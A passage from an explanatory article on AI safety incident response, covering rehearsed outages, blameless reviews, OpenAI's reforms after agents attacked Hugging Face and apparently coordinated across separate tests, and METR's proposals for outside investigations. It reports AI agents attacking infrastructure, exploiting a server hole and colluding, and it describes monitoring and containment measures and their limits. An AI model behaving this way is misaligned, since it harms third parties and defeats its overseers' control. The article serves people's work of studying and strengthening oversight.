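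Such practice takes money and working time, as does the reserve of skill that Gan and Gan calculate. Simulations can replace some routine work. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for particular skills. They think organisations have to judge task by task whether exercises can reproduce the variety of real cases.

### Rehearsed outages and honest reviews

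Software companies run drills in which engineers deliberately switch off part of a working system, usually when colleagues are ready to restore it, and see what breaks. The organisers know the fault they have introduced but often not all of its consequences, so a drill can reveal connections that nobody had noticed.

It can also test whether an alert reaches a person. Hugging Face's computers showed signs of the July attack over a weekend, but the security team didn't act until the Monday. A fake intrusion on an earlier Saturday might have exposed this weakness, even if nobody had imagined an attack by AI agents. OpenAI now plans to use tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and automated probes that continually check whether its defences work.

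Many software teams follow an outage with a blameless review, in which people explain what they saw and did without fear of punishment. A responder who expects blame has a strong reason to leave out the moment they were confused, which would teach others the most. The British firefighters who hid their improvisations behaved similarly.

*STELLA* (2017), a report by SNAFUcatchers, a group of software engineers and researchers, looks at how engineers repair their mental models after such surprises. Engineers know a running system only through screens and commands, and each has a partial mental model that becomes outdated as colleagues change the system. An outage shows where a mental model was wrong, and a good review lets engineers compare and correct theirs.

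The report also distinguishes surprises that fit a person's basic beliefs from those that overturn them. An agent finding a hole in a server is the milder kind. Discovering that agents in separate tests have been working together is more serious, because it undermines the assumption behind the tests. On 5 July, OpenAI's response leaders repaired the hole but continued to rely on that assumption.

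OpenAI says it is still examining the practices that shaped its response. It may be difficult to speak candidly in public when lawyers are closely involved, but an internal review could still record why staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue.

### What OpenAI changed

By late August 2026, some of OpenAI's reforms were in place and others were still plans.

| Aim | Already done | Still in development |
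|---|---|---|
| Notice trouble | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests for leading models | Monitoring of all work in which a model can use tools |
| Stop it | Pages at any hour, with an option to end the experiment | Tools to halt every run of one type, and automatic shutdown if nobody responds |
| Decide what it means | A general response plan for AI safety incidents | A list of behaviours that require escalation, and clearer rules on which teams take part and who decides |

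The monitoring is the largest change, but it relies on models' written reasoning, which is becoming a weaker cue as models reason more without writing. Some of OpenAI's other defences don't depend on that text. The company is isolating risky code in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls, so that one new flaw should not be enough for an escape. It also plans to use its own models to attack its defences continually and to run audits that look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

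Measures that OpenAI already had provided some protection. In a test built after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. Those instructions tell agents in general terms to stay within bounds, so nobody had to foresee the message board to write them. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood, and it sometimes needs to run models without those protections to measure what they can do.

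Bringing the right people together may matter most when a failure is new. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and wants specialists in alignment, security and training to respond together. This will help only if the first responder calls those specialists before deciding that the case is ordinary.

### Outsiders

According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigations of the worst incidents should establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It thinks investigators should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes address those causes.

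Investigating such a failure requires much more access than a visitor normally gets. METR asks that investigators be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. For the deepest investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first report to establish the basic facts sooner.

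Interviews could also cover the responders' reasoning, which was outside the remit of the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would embed outside assessors in the company, and OpenAI announced the same in November. An assessor who is already there when a failure begins doesn't have to spend the first days learning what the names in the logs mean. Months of reading ordinary transcripts could also teach the assessor what normal looks like, and Kahneman and Klein would want that experience before trusting a hunch that something is wrong. But an assessor who stays long enough to learn this may also come to share the staff's assumptions, so companies may still need new investigators who don't share them.
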